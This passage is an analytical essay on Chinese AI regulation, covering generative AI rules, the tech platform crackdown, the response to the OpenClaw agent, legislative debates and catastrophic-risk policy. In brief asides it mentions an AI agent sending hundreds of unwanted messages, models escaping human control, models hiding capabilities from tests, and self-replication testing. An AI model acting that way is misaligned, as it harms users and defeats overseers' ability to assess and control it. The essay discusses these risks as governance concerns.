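The frameworks also separate ideas that Xue and Zhao had combined. They place tolerance for new technology and room for error under the inclusive and prudent principle, and watching for risks and responding quickly under agile governance. The second principle of Framework 1.0 calls for fast action but does not include starting with light tools or treating firms as partners.

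## How far Chinese AI regulation has followed the idea

Binding rules are a better test of agile governance than policy documents, because companies have to obey them. China's regulators have usually written AI rules quickly, and they seem to have listened to firms while drafting. But they also require checks on public chatbots before release, a stricter measure than Xue and Zhao would have them try first.

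### The Interim Measures

On 25 November 2022, Chinese regulators finished a regulation on "deep synthesis", their term for text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The new regulation technically covered most such systems, as Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, but the internet regulator soon drafted another with more on text and training data. This became the Interim Measures, which took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Other AI rules have moved from draft to final text at a similar pace:

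| Subject of the rules | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 |
| Humanlike chatbots | December 2025 | By April 2026 |

The April 2023 draft required providers to ensure that both their training data and their chatbots' answers were "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle. According to The Star, all sources of training data also had to comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models were often built on open models such as Meta's Llama, which were trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that carry material China censors. The draft rule would therefore have set Chinese companies back by months.

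In the final text, the regulator limited the information controls to the output of systems that the general public can use. Sheehan calls this version "significantly less restrictive".

It is less clear who pressed for the change. The lawyer who told The Star about successful lobbying was speaking of draft policies in general, and officials who wanted a strong AI industry had their own reasons to retreat. Company influence on the deep synthesis rules is better documented. Sheehan found that Tencent had popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. Sheehan also lists Xue's institute at Tsinghua among the think tanks that contribute to AI rule-making, so Xue's colleagues had a way to put their views to regulators.

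The regulator published a draft, heard objections and corrected it within three months, which is close to what Xue and Zhao recommend. But it made the correction before anyone had to comply with the rule, so this was ordinary consultation done quickly. The correction also didn't carry over to the December 2025 draft on humanlike chatbots, which again included a requirement that companies train only on government-approved information. Officials may publish strict drafts expecting to relax them later.

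The final Measures still contain a demanding procedure. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. They register through an online registry that regulators created for recommendation algorithms, where developers report how they trained a system and on which datasets. By May 2026 nearly 800 models had completed the filing process, according to Yao Xu in Southern People Weekly.

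A national standard of April 2025 sets out what to test, listing 31 categories of risk, from banned content to unreliable service. The standard is only recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because it gives concrete criteria for the assessment that the Measures require.

Registration is a burden because companies must pass it before they launch, which makes it work much like a licence. A list of 31 risks could still be a light requirement if companies could work through it themselves and launch in the meantime. When the AI company Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

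The Measures are lighter for developers whose systems the public cannot use. Zhang Linghan (2026), a law professor in Beijing, argues in *Progressive AI regulation* that the Measures concentrate on services and leave room to develop the underlying models. Zhang Linghan also takes the word "interim" as a sign that the regulator is open to changing them. Yet almost three years after the regulator issued them, Yao was still suggesting that the filing method might need reform. Regulators have found it easier to add rules than to change existing ones. Since September 2025, for example, AI-generated content has had to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Agile governance would also require regulators to drop checks that prove useless.

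### The crackdown on technology platforms

Chinese regulators treated the country's large internet platforms very differently. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Days later the authorities made Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, cancel the world's largest share offering 48 hours before trading was due to start. They then disciplined companies in e-commerce, social media, ride-hailing and food delivery, after years of leaving them largely alone.

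In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021) explains this by how information moves through the Chinese state, whereas many foreign commentators attributed it to Ma's offence to the leadership or to infighting among the elite. In her account, the top leaders are powerful, but they are generalists with little time, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. As long as national policy favours innovation, those agencies avoid vigorous enforcement and report little bad news to the leaders. Companies lobby the leadership and play agencies off against one another, and censorship muffles public complaints. Problems therefore grow until they threaten social stability. Then the leaders step in, and every agency hurries to look tough.

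Angela Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that can only switch between two states, such as a simple heater's on and off. Courts do little to moderate these swings because their oversight of the agencies is weak. In HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022), she applies the same model to the start of the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, where local officials largely ignored doctors' warnings and the central government then responded with great force.

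In a 2026 interview, Kuo and Xue discussed whether the crackdown was a failure of the Chinese model or, in Kuo's phrase, "agility of a different kind". By the standards of the 2019 article, the crackdown was hardly agile governance, in which frequent small corrections are meant to prevent such sharp swings in policy. The authorities moved fast once they started, but they started years late, treated the companies as opponents and used heavy-handed measures early.

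That defence saves the theory but makes it harder to apply in China. If Angela Zhang is right, officials were slow because speaking up was risky, and an article advising them to act early does not remove that risk. Xue has a more favourable view of the system. "When a problem emerges, China quickly introduces relevant laws and regulations to address it," Xue told People's Daily in July 2026, in an interview that Pekingnology translated. Xue was talking about AI, and the record of the past five years largely supports the claim there, but the record on platforms does not.

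Angela Zhang's view of the crackdown's results has become more negative. In 2021 she thought it seemed to have strengthened the regulators and restored some balance between innovation and control, at least for a time. By 2024, in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she saw "few, if any, positive outcomes". The crackdown had failed to bring in new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the existing ones.

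The crackdown also affected AI regulation. Sheehan reports that it led officials working on the 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms to add limits on price discrimination and anti-competitive conduct. Some of the conditions that preceded the crackdown also exist in AI today, including a leadership that wants growth and companies that lobby well. Regulators had nothing comparable to the algorithm registry for the platforms. The registry gives them early information about what AI companies are building, though this helps only if someone is willing to act on it.

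### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent developed by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025 and became a craze in China. It can clear a user's inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights without supervision. To do this, it needs access to private data and the ability to communicate with the outside world, which makes it attractive to attackers. One user reported that it had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to a messaging app.

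In March 2026, about four months after OpenClaw's launch, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) relies on unnamed people who knew about the notices. Some employees could not install the software even on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices only required approval before installation. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

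Technical bodies meanwhile addressed the wider public. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), China's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, said OpenClaw combined weak default settings with high-level access to the user's system.

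The official response to OpenClaw comes closer to agile governance than the platform crackdown did. The authorities acted on warning signs before any known disaster, and they adapted their measures to the setting, with bans at some sensitive institutions and advice for everyone else. They could also easily withdraw a notice. Tencent, Alibaba and others continued to offer their own versions, and cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies to start-ups that built on OpenClaw.

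It was also an easy case, because the state was mostly telling its own staff what to put on office computers, as any cautious employer might, and did not have to restrain a powerful Chinese company. Because the notices were private, outsiders cannot tell why one bank received a ban and another a request for prior approval. There is also little sign of the partnership with firms that Xue and Zhao wanted.

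### Narrow rules or a single law

China has regulated recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, chatbots and content labels separately. Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that observers often call this approach "vertical" and contrast it with the European Union's "horizontal" approach. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI in one law. Chinese scholars disagree about how soon, and how far, China should move in that direction.

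Zhang Linghan defends the existing method as "small, fast and targeted". Regulators wait until a technology causes a visible problem, write a rule for it, and reuse parts of that rule for the next problem. Yao agrees and regards the EU as a warning, since Europeans are still arguing about how to apply their AI law to high-risk uses and will find the law very hard to amend. Yao would still borrow the EU's practice of sorting AI systems by risk and test it within China's existing rules.

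One argument for a statute is that it would carry more authority than the current rules. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin propose that China eventually move its rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation, which would make them easier to enforce. They also want clear law on who owns training data and how developers, service providers and users share liability. Liability is one issue that narrow rules handle badly, because it concerns courts and injured people at least as much as the internet regulator.

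Zhi and Dai would start with rules for particular sectors and add a comprehensive national law "once the necessary conditions are in place". Zhang Linghan also expects a fuller legal framework. The dispute is therefore narrower than it appears, and Yao objects mainly to a law that tries to cover everything.

In October 2025 legislators took a middle course, adding provisions on AI risk monitoring and security oversight to the existing Cybersecurity Law. Since then the government has moved towards a separate statute. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI Law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In early November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation but still had no unified national AI law.

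Agile governance is compatible with a statute if the statute is short. Legislators could decide who must register, who is liable and how a company can appeal, and leave the tests to standards that officials can revise. A detailed code covering every kind of system would bring back the pacing problem.

### Catastrophic risk

In March 2025 three university students died in the crash of a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed their approval of autonomous driving systems. They learned from a failure, as regulators are meant to do under agile governance, and the failure, though terrible, was limited. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, or escaped human control, regulators might have no comparable chance to adjust the rules afterwards.

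Zhang Linghan sees it as a strength that Chinese rules respond to observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This is sensible for companion chatbots, but for the worst risks it means waiting until after the event that the rules should prevent.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. The Measures require an assessment before release, but it does not focus on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Chinese authorities do take such events seriously. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and TC260's emergency guidelines set four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. The weak point is prevention during development. The paper compares this kind of prevention to fire-resistant building codes, and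 emergency response to fire escapes.

To fill the gap, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to the following steps:

1. It names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold for each capability.
3. It decides which safeguards it will apply if a model crosses a threshold.
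4. It repeats the tests at set intervals.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer whose model crosses a red line may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. Seventeen leading Chinese companies had already promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. Outsiders can check little of this. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results.

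Safety policies of this kind could keep part of the agile approach workable, because regulators would learn from tests instead of disasters and could still revise thresholds as evidence arrived. But a threshold gives no protection if nobody thought to measure the relevant capability, or if a model hides what it can do.

Xue doesn't rely on trial and error here either. In September 2024, Xue and other AI experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement calling on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". In the July 2026 interview, Xue named loss of control as the most concerning kind of AI risk, called advance preparation essential and warned that past experience would not be enough. Xue also wants to avoid a stage where AI improves itself without human engineers. These statements fit agile governance only if regulators reserve it for reversible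 mistakes and handle the gravest risks with a different kind of rule.

### Whether other countries could use it

Xue evidently does not think of agile, risk-based governance as purely Chinese, having described it as something the international community is exploring. But Xue also stresses how much rules depend on the society around them. In the 2026 speech that gave the history of the car, Xue said that the EU's data protection law reflects Europe's particular culture. Xue thinks Europeans and Americans are warier of AI than Chinese people because their societies remember the painful early stages of industrialisation. A regulator will probably find it easier to persuade the public to tolerate early mistakes in a country where people are optimistic about AI.

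Xue's Tsinghua colleague Zhu Xufeng expects some governments to borrow selectively from China's rules and others to write new ones jointly with China, according to Fu Bo (2026) in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?*, an article in Chinese state media. Wholesale copying seems unlikely. Yao points out that many countries modelled their laws on the EU's data protection rules just as Europeans were beginning to doubt them.

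Individual tools are the easiest part of China's approach for other countries to adopt. Sheehan thinks foreign regulators can learn from the algorithm registry even if they reject China's purposes for it, since the same disclosures could support censorship or democratic oversight. He also recommends writing several targeted rules in turn, because officials gain skill with each one. Like the registry, this method does not require a one-party state.

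Other countries would find the speed of Chinese regulation harder to copy. Angela Zhang argues that Chinese authorities can intervene with "lightning speed" because few institutions can stop them, and that this weak oversight also allows abuse. A democracy that wanted to act as fast would have to shorten consultation or limit court review, and would lose some of the protection that consultation and review provide.

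Yet governments with slower procedures have not always adopted rules later than China. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which took effect in January 2026. In June 2026, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues were still urging Chinese regulators to adopt a similar requirement.
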